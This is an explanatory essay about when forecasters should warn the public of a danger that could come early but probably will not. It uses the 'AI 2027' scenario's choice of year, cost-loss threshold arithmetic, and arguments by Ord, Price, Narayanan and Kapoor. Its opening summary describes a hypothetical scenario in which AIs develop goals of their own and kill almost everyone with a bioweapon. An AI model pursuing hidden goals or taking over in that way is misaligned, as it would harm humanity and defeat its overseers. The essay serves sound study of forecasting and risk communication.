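# Whether to Warn the Public About an Early Danger That Is Less Likely Than Not

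## The question, and the dispute over the year in "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" is a scenario about the near future of artificial intelligence, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, retold the plot in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. In the scenario, AI systems learn to write software well enough to speed up AI research itself. During 2027 they improve so fast that they become much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, a level the authors call superintelligence. The story then has two possible endings. In one, the leading American company keeps racing against China, its AIs turn out to have goals of their own, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and, with some luck, things go well.

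The two forecasters most closely associated with "AI 2027" used that year in the title even though both saw less than an even chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by the end of it. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compiles the group's past statements about AGI, by which it means roughly an AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For April 2025, it gives a median (the date by which an event is as likely as not to have happened) of 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, and 2031 for Lifland.

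The dispute over the year in "AI 2027" raises the general question of whether forecasters should warn the public about a serious harm that they think could arrive much sooner than most people expect, but probably will not arrive that soon. Speaking risks a false alarm, which is a warning followed by no event, while silence risks a miss, which is an event without a warning. Someone who keeps quiet whenever the chance is 20 per cent should expect a miss one time in five. Someone who warns at 20 per cent should expect four false alarms for each event, even if every estimate is exactly right, so a single false alarm is poor evidence that the forecast behind it was bad.

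### How the scenario came by its year

Kokotajlo's median for AGI reached 2027 in December 2022 and was still there in January 2024, when the team began its first draft. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, chiefly because he was convinced by an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing from AI benchmarks. By then the story was nearly finished. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, wrote on launch day in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the date stayed because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, and changing it would have been annoying. Lifland similarly told AXRP that shifting the events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and that everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

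The year also reflects Kokotajlo's view in particular. Lifland has said that the authors wanted the scenario to represent that view rather than a blend of everybody's, because a single person with the final say works better than a committee. A blend would have looked different, since Lifland's own median was 2038 when drafting began.

Putting the year in the title was a separate decision. Kokotajlo recalls that he argued for a while for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", until discussions within the team persuaded him that the title should include the year. An early objection came on 11 April 2025, when Randaly (2025) posted *Comments on "AI 2027"* on the forum LessWrong. The post called the branding "very odd", since the authors' stated medians for an earlier milestone, an AI that codes better than people do, were 2028, 2030 or 2033.

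Alexander's post plainly disclosed the gap. It said that Kokotajlo's median had slipped and that other members of the team had later ones. It suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team saw roughly one chance in five of events moving at least that quickly. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly because it worried that a single one would make it look surer than it was. The group also maintains that it stressed its uncertainty several times in the scenario, and it has since added a paragraph on the point to the foreword. Newspapers later compared the group's old modal year with a new median, and so reported a larger change of mind than had occurred. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030. AI Futures Project conceded that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026),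 the group's dates came slightly closer again. Readers could learn that 2027 was less likely than not by following the links, but not from the title alone.

### Mode, median and a chance of one in five

A forecast distribution gives a forecaster's probability for each date on which an event might happen, and for the event never happening. The following example is invented.

| Period, counted from today | Chance that the danger arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
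|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 20% | 20% |
| Years 4–6 | 24% | 44% |
| Years 7–9 | 14% | 58% |
| Years 10–12 | 9% | 67% |
| Years 13–15 | 6% | 73% |
| After year 15 | 15% | 88% |
| Never | 12% | |

The mode lies in years 4 to 6, which carry more probability than any other three-year stretch in the table. The median is year 8, when the running total of probability passes 50 per cent. A percentile is a point on that running total, so the end of year 3 is the 20th percentile and the end of year 6 is the 44th. The danger will therefore probably not have arrived by the end of its most likely period. This happens when a distribution has a hump in the near future and a long tail after it, which is how 2027 could be Kokotajlo's most likely year while his median was 2028.

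"Early" describes how a possible date compares with the date people expect, while "unlikely" describes how much probability the forecaster assigns. For the danger in the table, arrival in years 1 to 3 would be early and is unlikely, but the danger has an 88 per cent chance of arriving at some time. A cracked dam that engineers will replace in three years might have the same 20 per cent chance of failing before then, so a forecaster could truthfully give the same three-year warning about both. If those years pass quietly, the dam is no longer a danger, but the danger in the table still has an 85 per cent chance of arriving (68 of the 80 points that remain), so it would be a mistake to dismiss it because the early date has passed.

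The rule that one should speak only of what is more likely than not also works badly when the distribution is wide. Suppose the forecaster in the table learns nothing over the years except that the danger has not come yet. The chance that it comes in the next three years is 20 per cent at the start, 30 per cent at the end of year 3 (24 points out of 80), 25 per cent at the end of year 6 and 21 per cent at the end of year 9. These chances are all well below one half, so a forecaster who waits for even odds on the next three years will say nothing at any of these points about a danger that will very probably come. The forecaster could truthfully say at the start that the danger will probably come within nine years, but that gives the listener little reason to hurry.

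"Most likely" is harder to define for a story than for a date. Lifland gave AXRP the example of a very strange event that has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. Over three years, it has about a two-in-three chance of happening at least once. But a writer who always picks the most likely event for each month will never include it, so the story will come out too normal. Adding detail also makes a story less likely to be right as a whole. The writers made themselves name the exact goals that the AIs would end up with, and Lifland recalled giving that guess perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. Nobody, then, thought the whole sequence probable as written, and the dispute is over the date.

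### Ord's case for broad timelines, and the exchange beneath it

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 March, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argued against using single dates to forecast when AI will transform the world, because the uncertainty is too deep. His first reason is that well-informed people disagree widely about the timing, and continue to disagree even though they all respond to new evidence. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that equally well-placed colleagues rarely have the better judgment, when between equals they would have it half the time. His second reason is that the experts' own forecasts are already wide. In early 2026, the distribution given by Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, peaked in 2028 but included only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and a tenth of the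 probability was more than 25 years away.

Ord's own median is 2038 for the arrival of AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were bad and is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he gives about a one in five chance that such AI arrives within the next five years. Kokotajlo's median is for a different milestone, so the two are not strictly comparable.

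Disagreement among experts is a good argument against being sure that something will happen within a particular two or three years. How much it should change a less certain forecast depends on which other forecasters one regards as equals. One commenter under the essay put the chance that AI research would be fully automated at perhaps 25 per cent within two and a half years and 50 per cent within five, and thought that deferring to other experts barely changed these figures. The commenter agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, but held that most people in the field should work on the possibility that automation comes soon, because each person's effort counts for more in that case.

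Ord is firm that people should act on such a forecast. He imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, but who carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it will not erupt. Ord argues that uncertainty does not entitle the mayor to choose the convenient outcome. He is more cautious about public statements, and the same uncertainty is a reason to be careful with dates. He writes in his essay for Forethought that most people take a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened, and he expected "AI 2027" to meet some of this when its year came. He advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to say things that would discredit them if AI turned out to be slow.

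In the comments on the essay, a reader asked how to explain this to friends who do not think in distributions. Ord replied that he did not yet know the best way. He noted that scientists usually stay silent until their evidence is strong, for instance until it passes the 0.05 level of statistical significance. He did not think this was the right norm here, because the stakes are very high and policymakers need whatever partial evidence there is, but he admitted that such evidence is hard to communicate. He suggested telling people that leading forecasters cannot rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040, which gives both an early date and a likely date while keeping them distinct.

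The reader then argued that "AI 2027" should have been set in 2029 or 2030, because the medians were 2028 and 2031. Choosing the most likely year still felt a little disingenuous to the reader, who thought leaders in the field should be somewhat conservative about dates in public. The reader's concern was that even 2030 sounds like science fiction to most people, and that once 2027 has passed quietly, many of them will dismiss the authors and miss the point of the exercise.

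Another participant replied that someone might hold the opposite view, that it is prudent for such a leader to warn people of a significant risk that comes much sooner than they expect, even if it has less than a 50 per cent chance of coming then. The participant did not argue for this position at length. The same person guessed at why the authors chose the year they did. A manager who plans a project step by step may get four months and still promise six, because something usually goes wrong even though no particular mishap is likely. The participant compared a concrete story to the four-month plan, and also suspected that the authors wanted a year that would help the story spread.

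Lifland said that this last point had not been an explicit consideration. He thought it was fine to choose the mode, provided that it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are transparent about it. He gave some weight to the importance of telling people that things could get crazy very soon, though he was not sure that this had decided the matter. He also said it would probably have been reasonable for him to push for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's. Both the reader and Ord dated Kokotajlo's change of mind too early. They thought his median had already moved from 2027 when the writing began or was under way, but according to the group's record, it stayed at 2027 until the last months of editing.

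Lifland's percentile test rules out some scenarios set in a forecaster's modal year. If a forecaster gives 10 per cent to next year and 3 per cent to each year after it, next year is the mode, but it fails the test because the whole year lies below the 15th percentile. The mode in the table above passes. So does 2027, if Alexander's one chance in five is a fair summary of the team's view. Lifland offered no argument for 15 rather than 10 or 25, and a rule that admits anything above 15 per cent already implies that a minority probability can be worth publishing. The case for publishing therefore depends mainly on his other condition, transparency, on which the team's record is mixed.

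### Report, warning and recommendation

Part of the trouble in this exchange is that "warn" can refer to three acts. A report states a probability, such as "I put the chance at one in five within three years." A warning urges people to pay attention to the danger. A recommendation proposes what to do, such as halting the training of larger models. "AI 2027" did at least the first two. Lifland told AXRP that the authors wanted to write something specific enough for others to disagree with, and that a scenario makes the matter feel more urgent than an abstract argument does. The group's 2026 post on domestic regulation is a clearer example of a recommendation.

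One can support the report and oppose the recommendation. An economist might accept the figure of one in five and want it on every front page, but oppose a halt in one country because she thinks it would give the lead to a less careful rival. Some people also accept a report but object to the warning built on it. The reader who wanted a later year was content for the authors to publish their medians, but objected to the vivid story under an early date and worried about what the public would make of it afterwards. Ord's remarks on the scientific norm concern the report, while his worries about named years mostly concern the warning.

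Lifland's two conditions concern only whether the authors misled anyone about their forecast. A scenario could meet both and still be unwise to publish, if the loss of trust in 2028 outweighed the benefit of whatever people did in the meantime because of it. The reader and the participant who answered could have agreed on every number in the group's forecasts and still disagreed about the title, because they disagreed about whether a false alarm in 2027 would be worse than failing to warn of a real danger.

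## How likely a danger must be before a warning is worth giving

The warning threshold is the lowest probability at which a warning is worth giving, and it depends on how much harm a false alarm and a miss would each do. Let p be the probability that the danger comes within the period the warning covers. Let B be the harm that a heeded warning prevents if the danger comes, and c the burden of the precaution, which people bear whether or not the danger comes. Let K be the credibility that the warner and later warnings lose if the danger does not come.

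Someone who warns gains B with probability p, pays c for certain, and loses K with probability 1 − p. Someone who stays silent avoids both costs and forgoes the benefit. Warning is therefore the better choice when

pB > c + (1 − p)K.

Adding pK to both sides gives p(B + K) > c + K, and dividing by B + K gives

p > (c + K) / (B + K).

Suppose that B is 50 and c is 5, in any unit that suits the harm. If false alarms do no harm, K is 0 and the threshold is 5/50, or 10 per cent. The threshold rises to 9/54, about 17 per cent, when K is 4, and to 45/90, or 50 per cent, when K is 40.

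| Credibility cost K | Warning threshold | False alarms to expect for each event, if every warning comes at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9 |
| 4 | 17% | 5 |
| 6.25 | 20% | 4 |
| 20 | 36% | 1.8 |
| 40 | 50% | 1 |

In the row for 20 per cent, one of every five warnings should be correct and four should be false alarms. The correct warning saves 50 and the five precautions cost 25, which leaves 25 to cover the harm from the four false alarms, or 6.25 each. On these invented costs, a warning at 20 per cent is worth giving as long as a false alarm does less than an eighth of the harm that a heeded warning would avert.

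Setting the threshold to one half and solving for K gives K = B − 2c. Waiting until a danger is more likely than not is therefore the correct rule only when K has this value. In the example, a false alarm would have to do four fifths as much damage as the warning could avert. That seems implausibly high for a catastrophe, although K can include harm from the same catastrophe at a later date. In the invented forecast, the danger has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within three years and, failing that, an 85 per cent chance of arriving afterwards. If one false alarm makes people 10 percentage points less likely to heed the later warning, the expected loss is 0.85 × 0.10 × 50, or about 4 units. For K to reach 40, the false alarm would have to make them 94 points less likely to heed it. A warning at 20 per cent breaks even if the reduction is about 15 points, which may be possible, so it matters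 a good deal how much trust false alarms destroy.

The values of b and c hold only if people act on the warning. If only one person in ten does, the benefit falls to 5 and the cost of precautions to 0.5, and with K still at 4 the threshold rises from 17 to 50 per cent. A forecaster who expects most people to ignore a warning therefore has some reason to wait, although people who ignored a false alarm and lost nothing by it may also resent it less. On the other hand, a forecaster can lose trust by staying silent before a disaster. If that loss is 10 units, the threshold with K at 4 drops from 17 to 14 per cent.

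The forecaster bears much of the loss K, while nearly all of the benefit B goes to others. Forecasters who care only about their own reputations will therefore stay silent at probabilities where a warning would benefit the public.

### The cost–loss model in weather forecasting

Meteorologists have used the case K = 0 for a century and call it the cost–loss model. A user can pay C for protection or risk a loss L. If the probability of bad weather is p, going unprotected costs pL on average, so the user should pay for protection whenever p is greater than C/L. David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Thompson and Brier stated the decision rule in the 1950s, and Murphy developed the model from the 1960s.

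The few studies that have put figures on these costs found low ratios. Richardson lists 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A raisin grower who waited until rain was more likely than not would lose many raisins. These are small, repeated decisions, and the model assumes that the user cares only about average long-run expense. A danger that comes at most once has no long run to average over, but most people will pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, which would lower the threshold further.

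Because users have different ratios, no single threshold suits them all. Richardson compared two kinds of five-day rain forecast for the winter of 2001–02. A yes-or-no forecast was worthless to users whose ratio was below about 0.2 or above about 0.6. Forecasts that gave a probability helped a much wider range of users, since each could act at the probability that suited their own ratio. The same reasoning favours giving a probability with any public warning about AI. A family deciding how much to save and a government deciding whether to negotiate a treaty have very different ratios, and a warning without a probability leaves both to guess whether the danger has passed their threshold.

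In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Mark Roulston and Leonard Smith apply the model to Aesop's shepherd boy, valuing an hour's work by six villagers at $60 and the loss of three sheep at $600. At those values, the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10 per cent chance of a wolf, although up to nine in ten of his alarms could then be false. But the villagers stopped coming when about two in three of his alarms had been false. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

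Roulston and Smith then assume that people's response depends on the warner's threshold. In their simplest version, the share of people who act on a warning equals the threshold t, so a service that warns only above 60 per cent gets 60 per cent compliance. They also assume that every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common. If precautions cost next to nothing, the benefit of the warnings is proportional to t(1 − t²), because a higher threshold raises compliance but reduces the number of warnings. The benefit is greatest when t is 1/√3, or about 58 per cent. Britain's severe weather service used a threshold of 60 per cent for its early warnings, and Roulston and Smith think imperfect compliance might justify a threshold that high.

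This is the best quantitative case for waiting until a danger is more likely than not, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. Roulston and Smith say that assuming an even spread of forecasts is inappropriate for rare and extreme events, and that the relation between false alarms and compliance is poorly understood. If the public minds false alarms only a little and the cost–loss ratio is 0.01, the best threshold in their model can be about 30 per cent. Where high forecasts are rare and the public is quite intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5 per cent, because the forecaster hardly ever warns.

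A storm forecaster who gives no warning on Monday, when the chance of a storm is 30 per cent, can often give one on Wednesday, when the chance has risen to 80 per cent. A forecaster of an AI danger may never become that confident. When the possible arrival dates are spread over many years, the chance that the danger will arrive within the next three years can stay between 20 and 30 per cent for a decade. A forecaster who warns only at 58 per cent or above would give no warning during that decade.

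### When a measure takes years

The formula compares a warning now with no warning ever, but a forecaster can also warn later. In the invented forecast, the danger has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in years 1 to 3, 24 per cent in years 4 to 6 and 44 per cent after that. Suppose the warning calls for inspectors who need three years of training. If training begins today, there is a 68 per cent chance that the danger will arrive after they are ready. If it begins three years from now, that chance falls to 44 per cent, because they will not be ready until the end of year 6.

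The delay thus matters only if the danger comes in years 4 to 6, which has a 24 per cent chance. If the danger comes later, a delayed start still leaves enough time, and if it comes earlier, the inspectors would not be ready either way. With B at 50, an early start is worth 12 units. The only thing to subtract is the extra expense of starting early, since a forecaster who waits will probably ask for the same inspectors in three years. If that expense is 2 units and credibility is not at stake, starting now is worthwhile when the chance of arrival in years 4 to 6 is above 4 per cent.

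This reasoning favours warning early when the measures needed take about as long as the early period. If a measure takes two weeks, little is lost by waiting, and if it takes fifteen years, it won't help with an early arrival however soon it starts. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, for example, Toby Ord said that building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it were ten years away.

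Waiting can still be right if the forecaster will soon know more. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord doubts that this will happen with AI. He expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us, when only crude, hurried responses will be possible. He is probably right that nobody will learn the exact date much in advance. But forecasts change in the meantime, as Kokotajlo's did after "AI 2027" came out, so a listener who waited a short time would have learned something, though not enough to settle the matter.

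Acting early can also do harm if the danger comes late. In 2025 a computational physicist examined the code of the timelines forecast behind "AI 2027" and published a long critique. One of the forecast's curves assumed that the length of task an AI can complete keeps doubling, and that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an endless series of them takes only 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity in under four years however weak today's systems are. The physicist did not mind people building rough models, but objected to their basing life decisions on this one. The physicist advised them to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would backfire badly if the forecast were wrong.

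In reply, a writer who works on AI governance praised the technical criticism but disputed the advice, because most people do almost nothing about AI and those who had changed their plans seemed closer to a robust course than everyone else. The decisions the writer could find were mostly modest, such as saving less for a few years or putting off having children. The writer argued that carrying on as before is also a bet, based on a model that nobody has written down.

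The same writer was less sure about governance. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might enter government at once, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade building expertise, and a compromise between the two plans could work badly in either case. The writer accepted that there may be a strong case that false positives do more harm than false negatives here, since people who act on a short forecast and turn out to be wrong can lose legitimacy and damage their careers. But the writer did not find this obvious and thought it depended on the actual gains and losses.

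The physicist's criticism concerns p, while the reply mostly concerns the harms of warning and of not warning. Showing that a model is bad removes a reason to believe in an early date but is not evidence against one. Readers should return to the probability they would have given without the model, which for some of them was already above the threshold. The criticism is a strong objection to raising an estimate from 2 per cent to 20 per cent because of the model's curve.

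Neither side estimated the harm from rushing, which could be considerable. Ord lists work that produces results only after years, including doctorates, new research fields and new organisations. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close, and he is now glad he wrote it. If a warning leads a good student to abandon a doctorate that would have mattered in 2038, that loss should be counted in c. In the Wiblin interview, Ord advises hedging against early arrival without overcommitting to it, with different people specialising in different time horizons. He worries that companies will otherwise give up their principles to please whichever politicians are in power now.

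### "Big bang, low bar"

The threshold is low when B is large compared with c and K. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for this principle as memorable as "correlation is not causation", and he thinks that even well-qualified commentators forget the principle when they discuss AI.

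Price's main example is an editorial that the journal *Nature* published in 2023 under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors described talk of existential risk as fearmongering and contrasted it with serious discussion of actual risks. Price replied that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss the concerns of scientists such as Stuart Russell, certainly not with the confidence needed when the danger is so large. He accepts that there are major figures on both sides, but argues that those who want to set the danger aside need a much stronger case than those who want to examine it, because wrongly setting it aside could do so much harm. Emergency rooms similarly accept many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts put the heavier burden on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person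 is so bad. Philosophers discuss such cases as problems of inductive risk.

Price also recalls the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals on the booster rockets, concluded it would be too cold to launch safely. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about one in 100. Both figures are far below one half, yet nobody would defend the launch on the ground that the shuttle would probably survive.

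Price suggests a stricter comparison for AI, with the accident rate of commercial aviation. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper bound on an acceptable risk to the human species.

Price's slogan is a sound guide to what deserves attention, but it considers only the size of the harm and leaves out the drawbacks of responding. The dispute with *Nature* was partly about those drawbacks, since the editors believed that talk of doomsday draws attention away from present harms. If they were right, the drawbacks (c) were larger than Price supposed, whatever the probability of doomsday. Price replies that responsible regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk and that a joined-up approach would waste less effort. This is reasonable, though he gives no evidence about how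 much attention one topic takes from the other.

Ord's example of a mayor facing a 20 per cent chance of an eruption next year shows that how likely a danger must be depends on the response. Suppose that an evacuation plan and a yearly drill would cost 5 units and save 300 if the volcano erupted. They would be worthwhile at any probability above about 2 per cent. A second road out of the valley that cost 30 and saved 250 would be worthwhile above 12 per cent. Emptying the town for the whole year might cost 400 and save 1,000, which would make it worthwhile only above 40 per cent. At 20 per cent, the mayor should hold the drill, build the road if it can be ready in time, and leave people in their homes. Ord holds that doing nothing would be irresponsible, but it would also be irresponsible to treat the warning as enough reason for the most drastic measure available.

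### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

If a large harm lowers the threshold, a large enough harm seems to lower it to nothing. With c at 5 and K at 4, a harm of 90 million units would justify a warning at one chance in 10 million. Anyone could then demand a warning about anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger without a weapon asks for your wallet and threatens some unimaginable harm if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always offset your doubt by threatening a larger harm.

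The objection is strong against Price's bar of one in 10 million if someone uses that bar to defend expensive measures. It is weaker against Price's actual request that people take the danger seriously, because examining a claim takes little money or effort. It has hardly any force against a warning about a danger that is 20 per cent likely. In the worked example, the harm was only ten times the cost of the precaution, and people can decide to insure a house or leave a valley that has a one in five chance of flooding without accepting the stranger's reasoning.

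The harm done by warning also grows as warnings multiply. Countless dangers have a one in 10 million chance of happening, and people would soon stop listening to anyone who announced them all. In Roulston and Smith's model, compliance falls to zero as the threshold for warning does, so warnings issued at a low enough threshold would protect almost no one. With very small probabilities, it is also hard to tell whether a precaution would reduce the overall danger or add to it. The precaution may itself have a one in 10 million chance of causing an equally vast harm, which would cancel out its benefit. At 20 per cent, there is usually enough evidence to tell which risk is greater.

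### Probabilities that nobody can check

All of this assumes that someone has a usable value for p. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has one for human extinction through AI. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, but this would be unprecedented, and they do not think that animal extinctions or the industrial revolution are similar enough to help. A forecaster can also derive a probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for technological progress and its control. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as guesswork presented as numbers.

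They support this with a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent. A quarter of them put it at 12 per cent or higher, and a quarter at 0.25 per cent or lower. The median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38 per cent. A high estimate from the experts was at least 100 times a low one from the forecasters.

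Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust their estimate of a rare event, because the usual scoring methods barely penalise overestimating such events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better, and under another about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field and to take up forecasting.

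The law professor Matthew Tokson replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that governments often have to regulate before anyone can calculate a risk precisely, as with pandemics and climate change. Tokson also thinks the separate steps have precedents: machines already exceed people in narrow fields, AI systems have pursued goals their makers did not intend, and invasive species have wiped out native ones. Estimating each step and multiplying the results helps readers criticise the reasoning, but the uncertainty remains. If each of three estimates could be wrong by a factor of five, the product could be wrong by a factor of 125.

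Tokson also proposes using maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, whenever a new technology brings a non-trivial risk of catastrophe. Maximin doesn't require exact probabilities, but somebody still needs at least a rough estimate to decide which risks are non-trivial. Tokson uses a survey in which, he says, most AI experts put the probability of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. The median among the experts in the tournament was 3 per cent, so the estimate depends on which survey is used.

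A better answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is to ask whether the decision changes within the range of estimates. If a measure has a threshold of 10 per cent, estimates from 0.25 to 12 per cent fall on both sides of it, and the unreliability that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a serious problem. But nearly all the AI experts and many of the other forecasters give estimates above 0.1 per cent, so their disagreement hardly affects the decision on a measure with that threshold.

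Their argument is also weaker against forecasts of an early date than against forecasts of extinction. Nobody could check a forecast of extinction after it came true, but people will know within a few years whether AI had automated its own research by 2028. Tens or hundreds of forecasts, not millions, are enough to show that events a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance actually happen about 35 or 5 per cent of the time. Finding similar past events is still a problem, since a good record on elections does not prove much about AI. But date forecasts can build up their own record, as the AI Futures Project's series has begun to do.

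Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasting in universities or to its use by companies and other private decision makers. But they think the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is mainly an argument against some recommendations, such as a ban on openly released models. It is a weaker argument against telling the public that informed people put the chance of an early danger at one in five and disagree widely about it. Someone who thinks that nobody can estimate the risk also cannot easily claim to know that restrictions would increase it.

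### Precautions with dangers of their own

Strong versions of the precautionary principle would require action against any serious possible harm, even without proof. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that such a principle rules out every option, because precautions create risks too. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal. People who think the principle gives clear guidance are usually considering only some of the dangers.

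Ord favours a moratorium on building superintelligence, but in the interview with Wiblin he considers several ways it could backfire. It could provoke a political backlash, or computing power could build up while it lasted, leaving many developers just below the limit and ready to race when it ended. A reader of the 2025 critique worried that people might use short timelines to justify a harder line against China, making a war between great powers more likely.

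These dangers should be counted in c. Suppose the precaution in the worked example has a 5 per cent chance of causing a harm of 100 units. This adds 5 to its expected cost and, with K at 4, raises the threshold from 17 to 26 per cent. A warning about a danger with a one in five chance was worth giving before, but no longer is. The change is large enough that anyone who proposes a costly measure should have to estimate its side effects as carefully as the danger itself. But the new threshold is still well below one half, so the objection does not justify waiting until the danger is more likely than not.

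The objection is harder to answer when the warning prompts the wrong response. People who hear that superintelligence may be three years away could conclude that they should build it first. If that is the main effect, B is negative and no probability is high enough to justify the warning in that form. Greater certainty would not fix this, so the forecaster has to consider who is listening and what they are likely to do. "AI 2027" gives readers a reason not to race, because its scenario ends in catastrophe when the leading company keeps racing, but some readers will remember the date better than the ending.

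Sunstein still thought special caution made sense against catastrophic risks, particularly when people cannot assign probabilities to them, as long as they also consider the costs and dangers of the precaution. His position is close to Tokson's, but Sunstein puts more emphasis on those costs and dangers.

### Two legal tests

American courts already weigh both the probability and the magnitude of harm in some cases. *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore, drifted into a tanker, and sank with its cargo. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner who fails to take adequate precautions is negligent if their burden is less than the probability that the barge will break away multiplied by the gravity of the resulting injury. In the letters used above, c is less than pB, which is the cost–loss rule.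 Hand did not require the accident to be more likely than not, a test that few accidents would meet on any given day.

*Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) deals with what people may say about an uncertain event, rather than with precautions, the subject of Hand's formula. Basic, a manufacturing company, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and then agreed to a merger. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Some lower courts had held that merger talks become important to investors only once the companies have agreed in principle on the price and structure of the deal. The Supreme Court rejected this rule and held that the importance of a possible event depends on both its probability and its magnitude for the company. It reasoned that because a merger can end a small company's independent existence, talks can matter while the outcome is still in doubt.

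The Court also rejected the argument that investors need protection from tentative information because they will treat it as certain. Much of the resistance to publishing early dates for AI comes from the same worry. But the ruling did not require companies to volunteer everything they knew. Basic could lawfully have declined to comment, but it could not defend a false denial only on the ground that the two sides had not yet reached an agreement in principle.

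## Why scientists wait for strong evidence, and whether forecasters should

Ord used the 0.05 level of statistical significance as his example of how scientists stay silent until their evidence is strong. Researchers in medicine, psychology and many other fields use this level to decide whether to report an effect. It is useful there, but its purpose is narrower than people often suppose.

### What the 0.05 level controls

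Suppose researchers test whether a drug lowers blood pressure. They start from the null hypothesis that the drug does nothing, and work out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. If chance would do so less than 5 per cent of the time, they call the result statistically significant and report an effect. This convention limits one kind of error, wrongly reporting an effect, to about one in twenty tests of drugs that do nothing.

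A statistically significant result does not necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of being true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their tests have a power of 0.8, meaning that they detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect is real | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| There is no effect | 45 | 855 | 900 |
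| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 125 positive results are true, which is 64 per cent. Even with the significance level fixed at 0.05, this share depends heavily on how many of the hypotheses were true. If 500 were true, 94 per cent of the positive results would be true, and if only 10 were, about 14 per cent would be.

Even a careful writer like the philosopher Richard Rudner made this mistake. A footnote in his 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, says that someone who uses the 5 per cent level will be wrong once in every twenty times over the long run, but in the table more than a third of the reported effects are false. The same footnote quotes a statistics textbook that called the usual significance levels habits with no "rigid theoretical justification".

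Negative results are also easy to misread. If the tests in the example had a power of only 0.2, perhaps because the trials were small, they would miss 80 of the 100 real effects. A researcher who found "no significant evidence" of an effect would then have learned very little about whether it existed.

### Findings and forecasts

The convention of waiting for strong evidence mainly protects results that other people build on. If an experiment relies on five independent findings, each with a 90 per cent chance of being true, there is only a 59 per cent chance that all five are true. At 99 per cent each, the chance rises to 95 per cent. If scientists accepted every claim with a one in five chance of being true, they would soon be unable to rely on earlier results. Waiting also does little harm in much of research, because a larger trial can later find an effect that a small one missed.

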